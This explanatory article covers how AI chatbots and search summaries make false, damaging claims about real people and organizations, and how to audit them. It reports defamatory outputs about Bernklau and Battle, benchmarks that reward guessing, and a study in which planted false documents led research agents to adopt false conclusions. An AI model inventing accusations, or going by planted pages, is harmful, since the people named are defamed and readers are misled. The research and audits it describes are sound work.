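# Auditing what language models say about specific real organizations and people

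## What is being tested, and the kinds of false statement found

Chatbots and AI search summaries answer questions about named people, companies and events, and some of their answers are false and damaging. An audit measures how often this happens by asking the product about particular entities and checking its answers against independent records. An entity is a specific real person, organization or event that can be named and told apart from others.

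Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported for decades on trials at the district court in Tübingen. In 2024 he typed his name and his town into Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, to see how articles from his culture blog came up there. *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* (Magnussen and Böhme, 2026) quotes a false answer from August of that year, which said that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from the Tübingen area faced charges of abusing children and dependants and had confessed in court. Other false answers described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a con man who preyed on widows. Copilot also gave his real address and telephone number, with directions. In a broadcast, available as an English transcript on the video platform alugha, Bernklau recalled asking whether he was really a father. Copilot replied that he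 was, and that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family.

The crimes were real, but other people had committed them. Bernklau had written about their trials.

Prosecutors turned down Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person counted as the author of the accusations, according to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*. After a Bavarian data-protection official contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but they returned about three days later. Bernklau told the technology site The Register that Copilot then seemed to block his name altogether. The AI Incident Database preserves that report as *Microsoft Bing Copilot accuses reporter of crimes he covered* (2024). Magnussen and Böhme describe the block as an output filter, a rule outside the model that stops answers containing certain text, and they object that it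 also hides a journalist's work from readers and employers.

The block did not work everywhere, or did not last long. After the broadcast, a writer for The Decoder asked Copilot about Bernklau and got a summary of the news coverage, with links to several unrelated videos (*Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*). Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) reproduces a corrective answer that a user in the United States received on 22 September 2024, and attributes it to Microsoft engineering a reply for the purpose. The Decoder's experience suggests a simpler cause, that the search engine had found the reports about Copilot's error. Bernklau's attempt at legal action initially failed, according to *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes* (Ibrahim, 2026).

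### How an answer comes about

Copilot runs on a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next word is, given the text so far. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete, without looking up facts at any point. Developers train the program by adjusting it over an enormous body of books, articles and web pages until it predicts that text well. According to Nieman Lab, newspapers had printed Bernklau's name with many stories about abuse and fraud, so words about those crimes became likely to appear near his name.

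That answer comes from training. Many products also use retrieval, which means that they fetch web pages or documents as the model answers and add them to the text it continues. The model still predicts words one at a time. Copilot used retrieval, with Bing supplying the pages.

Nieman Lab assumes that Bernklau's articles were in the training data, and they may well have been, but some evidence suggests that Copilot retrieved its material from the web. Bernklau told The Register that he had also entered the name and town of a judge he knew. Copilot named the judge as the culprit in a sexual abuse case in which he had convicted a psychotherapist a few weeks earlier. A verdict that recent is very unlikely to have been in any training data. Copilot probably fetched a correct report of the trial and the model then confused the judge with the defendant, which would mean that retrieving an accurate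 web page doesn't prevent a false answer.

### Why the audit tests the product

People use a deployed system, which combines the model with instructions, filters and web search. Researchers often send questions straight to the model instead, through its API (the programming interface that providers sell to software developers), because this is faster and cheaper than typing into a chat page. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) object in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that chatbot users never encounter the API. Some auditors build a copy of a chatbot, but Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) warn in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that the results may not match those from the real chatbot. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) also treat models and the systems built on them as separate concepts.

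Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between chat pages and APIs for some products in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They put identical questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, asking each question five times through the chat page and five times through the closest matching API. The chat pages scored 3.4 percentage points lower in accuracy on average and were less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on the chat pages, against 96.9% through the API. Web search does not explain the difference, since the researchers switched it off for ChatGPT and Claude and instructed Gemini not to use it. They also tried adding publicly circulating copies of the hidden instructions that providers place before each chat to the API requests. This brought consistency close to the level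 of the chat pages but did not reduce the accuracy gap.

This may not fully apply to questions about real people, because Wang and colleagues could not confirm that both routes used the same version of a model, and their questions came from standard benchmarks. On one of those benchmarks, AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge, the seven systems ranked in almost the same order by either route (a rank correlation of 0.96). On MMLU, a general-knowledge test where all the scores were close, the two rankings were only weakly correlated (0.11). A test through the API may well reveal which of several models is much weaker on facts, but it is a poor basis for stating how often a particular product gives a false answer.

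Even within one product, the same question can get different answers, for several reasons:

- The model usually draws its next word partly at random, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer.
- Providers may send different accounts or requests to different versions of a model without disclosing it.
- Chat history, stored memories and other signals from the session can shape the reply.
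- Web search may run on one occasion and not on another, and the pages it finds change.
- Providers update their systems, often silently, so that even a named model is what Kirgis and colleagues call a moving target.

When a reporter at The Register asked Copilot for articles he had written, it listed headlines that did not exist. He repeated the query later and got links to real articles.

A single false answer shows that a system can produce a false statement, but not how often it does. Bernklau's discovery was not an audit, so it does not show how many other court reporters are falsely accused in the same way, or how many of the people who asked about him saw the accusation. In an audit, the auditor chooses a list of names in advance, asks the deployed system prepared questions about each, records every answer, checks the claims against an independent record such as a court docket or company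 register, and reports what share were false. That share depends on whether the auditor counts claims or answers. If an answer contains ten claims and one is false, the error rate is 10% of claims and 100% of answers.

### Eight kinds of inaccuracy

Magnussen and Böhme sort false statements about people into eight kinds. The examples are also theirs, some from reported cases and some invented for illustration.

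| Kind | What goes wrong | False statement | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The detail is pure invention | A former student accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment, with a newspaper article as the source | Turley has no connection with sexual harassment |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it changes | Martin Bernklau committed abuse and fraud | He reported on such crimes |
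| Relation | A real link between two entities turns into a different link | Celina Euchner is the wife of the rapper Kontra K | She interviewed him |
| Identity | People with the same or similar names trade facts or merge | One Senator Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and again from 1929 to 1930 | Felix Grundy served the earlier term, Joseph R. Grundy the later one |
| Time | A date shifts, or the information is out of date | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | She resigned in February 2023 |
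| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama's birthplace is Kenya | His birthplace is Hawaii |
| Context | A statement moves into a setting that changes its meaning | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from one of his songs |
| Inference | The model guesses a trait or passes a moral judgement | Alice is a woman and a mother | Alice is a woman with no children |

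Fact errors include the worst inventions, such as the false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whose case later became the subject of a data-protection complaint, was a convicted murderer. They also include invented relationships, because a relation error must distort a real one. Role errors can reverse a person's reputation even when almost everything else in the statement is true. For example, a model described Brian Hood, the whistleblower in a bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank, as one of the criminals convicted in it.

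One answer can contain several kinds of false statement. AI output described the activist Robby Starbuck as a participant in the Capitol riot, which is an error of fact, and as unfit to raise his children, which is an inference. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports the resulting lawsuit. The kind of error also does not show how harmful a statement is. Magnussen and Böhme use the radio host Mark Walters as an example of an error of relation, because ChatGPT output called him the treasurer of a foundation that had actually given him an award. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that the damaging part, and the reason he sued, was an accusation that he had embezzled the foundation's money.

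To build the scheme, Magnussen and Böhme searched incident databases, legal complaints and the research literature. They found very few documented cases, so they filled the gaps from known weaknesses of language models. They started with five kinds of false statement and expanded the list to eight after discussions with experts. The list is useful for sorting errors, but it doesn't show which kinds are common.

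The classification was also written for people, but most of it applies easily to companies. An answer can invent a lawsuit against a firm, name the firm that reported a fraud as the one that committed it, call a supplier a subsidiary, or give a former chief executive as the present one. It can also take a sentence from a company's satirical advertisement out of context, just as it can a song lyric. Identity errors are a particular hazard because parent companies, subsidiaries and unrelated firms often share most of a name. The location and inference categories apply only in part. A firm has no birthplace or home address, but it has a registered seat and places of business, and an auditor must decide which of them a question is about. Guesses from a person's sex, race or nationality have no counterpart for a company, but moral judgements ("a dishonest firm") do.

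Magnussen and Böhme decline to call everything in the table a hallucination, though many writers would. One reason is that researchers do not agree on what the word covers. Of the papers Magnussen and Böhme compare, some count nearly any factual error, while Bang and colleagues exclude an answer that matches the training data but has gone out of date. Magnussen and Böhme read the term as excluding confusion between namesakes, misunderstanding of time and incomplete answers. They also think that different causes need different repairs. A narrow definition keeps these causes apart by counting as a hallucination only a statement that neither the model's training data nor the documents it was given support. Bernklau's supposed confession was a hallucination, since no article said he had confessed to anything. The answer about Sturgeon was not, if it repeated text that was true when written. A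 false rumour that a chatbot copies faithfully from a web page is not one either.

Whether an audit should count that copied rumour depends on who wants the result. Magnussen and Böhme want a benchmark to count only the inaccuracies the model itself introduces, which suits a developer trying to repair a model. But this leaves out part of the harm to the person named in the rumour, because readers see the same sentence whatever its origin. An audit of a deployed system should count the rumour, and note where it came from if the answer cites a source.

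### Who runs such tests

When developers test their own products, they can see which version of the model answered, which pages the search returned, and whether a filter blocked or changed the answer. They want to find the faulty part and check whether a change fixed it. Academic researchers mostly want to compare systems and explain the errors, and they have to do so without access to this information.

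Watchdog groups and broadcasters look for harm to the public. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, two European organizations, questioned Microsoft's chatbot, then called Bing Chat, about the Bavarian, Hessian and Swiss elections of October 2023. The chatbot invented scandals about real politicians, and Microsoft seemed "unable or unwilling to fix the problem", according to AlgorithmWatch's *AI Chatbot produces misinformation about elections*. The BBC has examined how AI assistants represent its news, and Stanusch and colleagues (2025) cite this among several such tests in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*. A broadcaster also has its own stake in accuracy, since a garbled answer may name it as the source.

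People worried about their reputation want to know what a stranger will read after typing in their name. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes a browser tool built for this purpose and two studies with 303 residents of the European Union, in which 72% of participants wanted control over what a model associates with their name. Such self-audits are hard to do well, they note, because a detail may surface in one context and not in another, and because outsiders cannot inspect the commercial models. The tool queries models through the API, giving them sentence fragments to complete, and its results describe what a model associates with a name. A person who wants to know what ChatGPT or Copilot tells other people still has to ask the product itself, more than once.

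## Why a model without web search invents facts about real people and organizations

When web search is off or does not run, a model can answer only from its training, and it is most prone to error about people and organizations that the training text rarely mentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the first author, the OpenAI researcher Adam Kalai, as an example. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title, and they dated it 2002, 2005 and 2007, though he finished it in 2001. Models seldom make such mistakes about Einstein, because his birthday and dissertation appear often in training text.

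Repetition matters for these facts because no rule lets a model work them out. A model can write grammatical sentences it has never seen because every sentence in its training text is an example of grammar, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it work out Kalai's. Kalai and his co-authors call such facts arbitrary. The founding date of a small company and the name of its auditor are also arbitrary.

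### The bound from facts seen once

Pretraining trains a model to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make false statements about arbitrary facts even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their result extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which covered neither questions nor answers such as "I don't know".

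Both results rest on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 random birthday notices, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. Then about 20% of further notices will be about people who have not yet appeared. The share of facts seen only once therefore indicates how much is still missing.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the paper that appeared in Nature, give this lower bound:

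error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- The error rate is the share of the base model's answers that are false.
- N is the number of training examples, each of them a question with a response.
- s is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N.
- E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, which is 364 for a birthday. Where questions differ, the smallest number counts.
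- δ is the model's calibration error. To find it, one takes all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and compares how often the model produces them with how often they occur in real text.

The bound holds with at least 99% probability, assuming that the training data contain no falsehoods, that "I don't know" always counts as acceptable, and that people ask about each topic as often as it appears in the training data. Each question must also have one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and was picked at random from a fixed set, independently of the answers to other questions. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher where the training text contains mistakes or offers several ways to state a fact.

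The proof starts with sorting a list of statements, half of them true and half false, which is easier than answering questions. A base model can do this if every statement it gives a high enough probability counts as true. Kalai and colleagues show that a well-calibrated model's error rate when it produces statements is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts them. The key step, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, concerns people who are missing from the training data. The model's probabilities cannot depend on a birthday it never saw, so the date might as well have been drawn at random after training, and the model's sorting is no better than a coin toss. If such people make up 20% of the questions, they add 10 percentage points to the sorting error, which implies an error rate of at least about 20% when the model produces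 statements.

Kalai and colleagues use the same figure in their example, where a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training. The full formula gives a lower figure. With 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20 million of which concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else, s is 0.20, the term 2/E is about 0.005, and the term with N is about 0.015, so the bound for a perfectly calibrated model is 18%. With only a million examples, the term with N grows to 0.12 and the bound falls to about 8%, so "at least 20%" is an approximation for very large amounts of text. The 2026 paper also describes a calibrated model that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a random date for everyone else, so it would be wrong about 20% of the time.

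In that model, the facts seen once are all correct. The errors concern people who never appeared, and the share of facts seen once is only an estimate of how often questions about those people will come up. A real model may also fail to retain a fact that appeared once in its training data, which would add to the errors. An auditor cannot use the formula to predict the error rate to expect in an audit, because the formula is based on people asking about Einstein far more often than about an unknown plumber. An auditor who picks names evenly from a company register will ask mostly about obscure firms and could find a much higher error rate.

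The bound does not explain all inventions. Authors list their publications on web pages, in CVs and in journal references, so few titles should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself is at fault, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Tests of the bound and replies to it

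Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each with an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of records seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. Language models they fine-tuned on short biographies also invented more when more facts appeared only once. The strength of the effect varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns use the bound to predict the direction of change, but not a specific rate.

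They also changed calibration while keeping the once-seen share fixed. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples made a model overconfident about those examples and reduced invention by up to 40%. This fits the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the bound.

Post-training changes calibration too, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. For example, a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never invents anything. It is badly calibrated because real text contains birthdays that the program never states, so the bound allows an error rate of zero.

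A model cannot avoid inventing facts just by being poorly calibrated, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the assumptions of 2023, including that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and that true statements are rare. They prove that invention depends on how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. If it does so at all, some of those statements will very probably be false, however it is calibrated, and more training data alone cannot remove the problem. A model can avoid invention by repeating what it has seen or by declining to answer.

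The assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely fits birthdays better than many other facts about people, because a surname can hint at a nationality and a job title at a degree. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop this assumption because some untested scientific ideas are more plausible than others. They trained models on data about materials and gene regulation, and found that the models made more correct discoveries when a larger share of the facts in the data appeared only once. In their theory, the same tendency produces both discoveries and falsehoods, at a ratio that depends on how plausible the candidate statements are. If each candidate has an even chance of being true, a model makes one false statement for every discovery. That ratio works well for a chemist who can test the results,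 but a reader who looks up a stranger's name usually has no such test.

### Why post-training leaves the guessing in place

Chatbots can decline to answer but often don't, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and finished models, so they end up selecting for guessing.

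Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors and state the penalty in the question. If an error loses L points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3, and 90% for a penalty of 9.

The 2026 paper tested this on four leading models of late 2025, using the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. It compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The guess rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly rather than declined, out of all those it did not answer correctly. The wrong answers and guess rates are calculated from the published scores by subtraction, so rounding may put them off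 by a few points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Guess rate | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard | Guess rate with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 97% | 61% | 9% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 86% | 42% | 14% | 24% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 92% | 36% | 15% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 48% | 34% | 20% | 30% |

Gemini answered the most questions correctly but almost never declined the ones it couldn't answer. The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included the penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without the safeguard, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every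 question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad. It does not show how much of the guessing in today's products comes from such scores, because Kalai and colleagues did not compare models trained under different scoring rules. They also acknowledge that users rarely state how sure an answer should be. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a new neighbour will not usually specify a penalty for errors.

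Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation outright. They argue that a transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, must always produce some continuation and cannot detect that it lacks a fact. On their view, "I don't know" is just another learned phrase, and better scoring can change how often it appears but cannot make it depend on whether the model lacks the fact. As evidence, they cite their own earlier experiments, in which an outside program stopped all false answers by checking each claim against a structured database and blocking any it could not confirm. But the success of an outside check does not show that the model has no useful internal signal of what it doesn't know, and researchers have found such signals.

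### Signals inside the model for known and unknown names

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined these lists in two versions of Google's small open model Gemma 2, then repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that split each list into components, many of which respond to one recognizable thing. Each component corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that researchers can add to the list or subtract from it.

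Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. Some directions in the models' internal activations were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones. The directions that best separated the two groups did so for all four types of entity. The unknown-name direction was also active for the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the altered film title "20 Angry Men". As the researchers point out, sorting entities into known and unknown this way is rough, because a model can guess a fact about an unfamiliar player or miss the particular facts asked for about a familiar one.

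The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 100 questions about unknown entities while changing the strength of the known-name and unknown-name directions. Strengthening the unknown-name direction in the smaller Gemma raised refusals to almost 100%, and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had declined to answer about before the change. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama.

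These interventions added values about twice as large as those already there, so they show what the directions can do, but not how much they matter in normal use. But when the researchers removed the unknown-name direction altogether, refusals dropped sharply, so the unaltered model probably depends on it. They had found the direction in the base model, which suggests that post-training taught the chat model to decline by building on a distinction that was already present. This contradicts Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that nothing inside a transformer can signal when it should decline.

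But the signal for an unfamiliar name doesn't detect missing facts, so a model that recognizes a name may answer even when it lacks the particular fact requested. Kalai's dissertation could be an example, since his name is on many papers but the dissertation's title probably appears in few places. Nobody has examined the internals of those three chatbots to check. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which the mechanism for recognizing names misfired and caused hallucinations.

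In their own study, they examined why models answer despite such signals. They gave ten open models, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before the first word of each answer, they compared the model's strongest tendency to answer with its strongest tendency to decline. This comparison separated the two kinds of question fairly well, averaging 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, the tendency to answer was stronger for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. Earlier layers strengthened the tendency to answer, and later ones weakened it, often by too little. A small program that read the relevant parts of the network chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models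 did, and it also worked on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters.

This extends Ferrando and colleagues' finding to newer models, but not to the largest commercial ones. The questions were unanswerable for reasons other than a person's obscurity, such as a missing document or a matter with no definite answer. It remains unclear how well the leading chatbots of late 2026 distinguish recognizing a name from knowing facts about the person or organization.

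An outsider cannot read a commercial model's internal numbers, and word probabilities are a poor substitute. In *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) took 157 biographies written by an early version of ChatGPT and labelled each short unit of text, such as a date or a place, as correct or invented. They found inventions in 9% of the first six words of a sentence and 36% of the last six. This fits the account of arbitrary facts, because sentences in a biography tend to open with the person and end with a date, a place or an employer. The researchers used 17 other models to calculate how improbable each word was. With one of them, Llama 3 8B, improbability identified inventions little better than chance (0.57 on the same scale), while a method that also considered context reached 0.78. The study did not include ChatGPT's own probabilities,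 which might have done better.

### How a name can attract somebody else's facts

The bound concerns facts absent from training, so it does not explain why a model would mistake a well-documented reporter for a criminal. The usual explanation for such role errors is that the model associates a name with words that appear near it, as Nieman Lab suggested for Martin Bernklau. Ackermann and Emanuilov describe how training places "Socrates", "Plato" and "Athens" close together in a model's internal numbers because the words occur together, but this closeness does not record who taught whom. A whistleblower's name may likewise end up close to "bribery". If the model keeps that link but loses the grammar that showed who reported the crime and who committed it, its most likely continuation may attribute the crime to the whistleblower. Ackermann and Emanuilov argue for this account of training but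 do not test whether it produces role errors.

The film models of Miao and Kearns come closest to demonstrating that association causes such errors. They generate each item in a record from only the item before it, so every neighbouring pair in a false record occurred in some true one. A model might follow an actor with a co-star he really worked with, then follow her with a film she made without him, producing a false record from true pairs. Modern chatbots process the whole passage and are much better at keeping track of who did what, so this shows that association can cause such errors in a very crude model, not that it did so in Bernklau's case.

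Some evidence suggests how a model might confuse people who share a name. Ferrando and colleagues found that early layers combine the parts of a name at its last token, and that later layers retrieve facts about the entity from there. Two people called John Smith would then share the same starting point, and only the surrounding words, such as a town or a profession, could distinguish them. A question about an unknown person with a celebrity's name could also activate the known-name direction and lead the model to give the celebrity's biography instead of refusing. Both inferences are conjecture because the experiments did not include namesakes.

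Researchers could test both accounts in a controlled experiment by training a model on invented people, some of them reporters and some defendants, and varying how often each name appears beside a crime and how many people share the name. If association causes the errors, the model should mistake a reporter for a defendant more often as his name appears beside more crimes, even though every training sentence states his role correctly.

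## What web search fixes and what it gets wrong

Web search can supply facts that a model never saw in training or failed to retain, so it prevents many of the fabrications that occur when a model answers from training alone. It also introduces errors, because a search may return a page that is outdated, false or about somebody else. The model can also misread an accurate page, as Copilot probably did when Bernklau entered a judge's name.

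### How a product builds the answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether John Smith, a builder in Leeds, has ever been in court. A typical product answers in six steps, and each step can introduce a different error.

1. The model either calls the search tool or answers from training. If it doesn't search, a little-known name is as risky as it was before.
2. The model writes a search query. If "builder" and "Leeds" drop out of it, the results will cover other John Smiths. A query such as "John Smith fraud conviction" favours pages about fraudsters.
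3. The search engine returns a list of results, and the system selects a few pages. They may be out of date, false or about a namesake.
4. The system places text from those pages before the model, often only in excerpts. The model may mistake a witness for the defendant, or the excerpt may stop just before the paragraph that reports an acquittal.
5. The model writes the answer from several pages and from whatever it retains from training. It can join two men into one biography or turn an accusation into a conviction.
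6. The system attaches citations. A link may lead to a page that doesn't contain the claim, and a quotation may differ from the original.

### How much search helps

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025, since updated with tests from August 2026) compared the same four models with and without their built-in search. Each model answered 783 questions about facts older than its training cut-off, once with search off and once with up to two searches allowed. Another 288 questions were about things that had changed since training, such as who currently runs a company, so a model needed search to get them right. The table shows the share of correct answers.

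| Model | Older facts, no search | Older facts, built-in search | Recent changes, built-in search | Recent changes, separate Google search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.5% | 90.7% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1% | 86.8% | 66.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 85.3% |

Search raised accuracy on older facts by 14 to 33 percentage points, and the smaller models gained most. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern when models checked text for hallucinations. Search results helped the weaker models more, but some of them still did worse than the best models did without search.

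For the last column, a simple program sent every question to Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. This beat the built-in search by at least 19 points for every model, so the right answers were easy to find and the products' own searches often missed them. Part of the gap arose because the models did not search for 6% to 12% of these questions, and every answer they gave without searching was wrong.

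Search also made some correct answers wrong. Claude Haiku searched for 681 of the older facts. Without search, it had answered 243 of those questions correctly and 438 incorrectly. With search, 33 of the correct answers became wrong and 295 of the wrong answers became right. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, since the model answered each question only once under each condition.

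Two annotators sorted samples of the wrong answers that followed a search by cause. For older facts, 50% to 60% of the failures came from a poor query, 23% to 40% from weak or outdated pages, and 11% to 17% from misreading a page that contained the right answer. For recent changes, bad pages caused about as many failures as bad queries. These figures are rough, because some of the published numbers conflict. For example, the shares for GPT-5 on recent changes add up to 107%. One table also lists 418 wrong answers from GPT-5 without search, but its accuracy of 75.5% would mean about 192.

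The answers were also easier to find by searching than answers to most questions about private individuals, because Kale chose facts that an ordinary search would turn up in its first one or two results.

OpenAI has published charts of its own models' results on FActScore, a test that counts false claims in biographies the models write. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* covers seven models up to GPT-5, whose rates of false claims ranged from 3.7% to 37.7%. *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* covers five of the seven, whose rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.7%. Because the second chart omits two models, the ranges are not a strict before-and-after comparison, but the highest rate with search was still far below the highest without it.

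Errors were more common in everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 4.5% to 12.9% of claims were incorrect, depending on the model, and that 4.8% to 22.0% of responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. All these models are more than a year old.

### Few pages, old pages and planted pages

Search should help most with people whom the training text rarely mentions. In *ADAM* (2025), a test of biographical knowledge, retrieval improved accuracy most for lesser-known individuals. But the system retrieved facts from a biographical database built for the purpose, while a web search for an obscure person may find one directory entry, several namesakes or nothing.

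When a search finds nothing useful, the model falls back on its training data. Kalai and colleagues point out that their argument about scoring also applies to models with search, so the incentive to guess remains. When a search finds only one page, no other page can contradict it, so one mistaken blog post may determine the whole answer.

Old pages cause a different problem because they were often accurate when written. A report of an arrest may stay online for years after the charges fail, and an old staff page may still list a director who has left. If the product leaves out the date, it turns information that was once correct into a false claim about the present.

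Someone may also publish a false page on purpose. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how such pages affect research agents, which run many searches and compile a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, used a model to write documents supporting it, and inserted these into the agents' search results without publishing anything online. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

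Without the misleading documents, no report reached the false conclusion. With one document, 54.7% of reports reached it, on average across two open-source agents that each ran on three models. Adding more documents never raised the average above 61%. The document's rank in the search results made almost no difference, but its timing had a large effect. When it arrived just before the agent wrote the report, 85.5% of reports reached the false conclusion, compared with 40.5% when it arrived at the start and later searches could still displace it. Documents that looked like academic papers misled the agents more often than those that looked like social media posts (61% compared with 37.5%).

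Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports after receiving one document and in 54% after receiving three. The researchers could not alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. Three documents that appeared to come from highly regarded institutions misled it in 54% of reports, compared with 8% for three that appeared to come from institutions of low standing.

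Before the experiment, the researchers asked five models, including the three that ran the open-source agents, to check each document on its own using search. They kept only the documents that all five classified as misleading. The three models still relied on those documents when they came up during a research task. Telling the agents to verify evidence helped, but not reliably. On one agent, it cut the share of misled reports from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model.

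The experiment did not measure how often a planted page would reach a chatbot's search results, because the researchers put the page there themselves. It also did not focus on questions about named people. An obscure name is probably an easier target than a widely studied topic, since few other pages compete for a place in the results.

### Two people in one paragraph

A product can also produce a false answer from pages that are all correct. Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who teaches aviation and runs a business called The Aerospace Professor, sued Microsoft in July 2023 over what Bing showed for his name. *AI & Your Business* (2024), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, quotes the AI-written summary from his complaint. The summary identified him as The Aerospace Professor and continued, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", for seditious conspiracy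 and levying war against the United States.

Those facts were about Jeffrey Leon Battle, who was guilty of trying to join the Taliban shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The summary linked to his Wikipedia page. The two men spell their first names differently, and Jeffrey Leon Battle has a middle name, so the sources contained some evidence that they were different people.

The law professor Eugene Volokh ran the search and got a summary that treated the two men as one person. He notes in The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Lawsuit Against Bing Based on Allegedly AI-Hallucinated Libelous Statements* that an ordinary list of search results would have kept them separate. The summary linked the two sets of facts with the word "However", which implied that both were about the same man, and Volokh knew of no other website that made the connection. He therefore doubted that Microsoft could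 use the US law that protects websites from liability for material others supply, because Bing itself had created the false part.

No court has decided whether the summary in Battle's case was defamatory. On 23 October 2024, in *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland ordered the two sides into private arbitration and paused the lawsuit. Battle had held a Microsoft account since 2003, and its terms required U.S. customers to arbitrate disputes over services including Bing and Copilot. Battle, who had no lawyer, argued that his claims fell outside those terms, but the judge disagreed.

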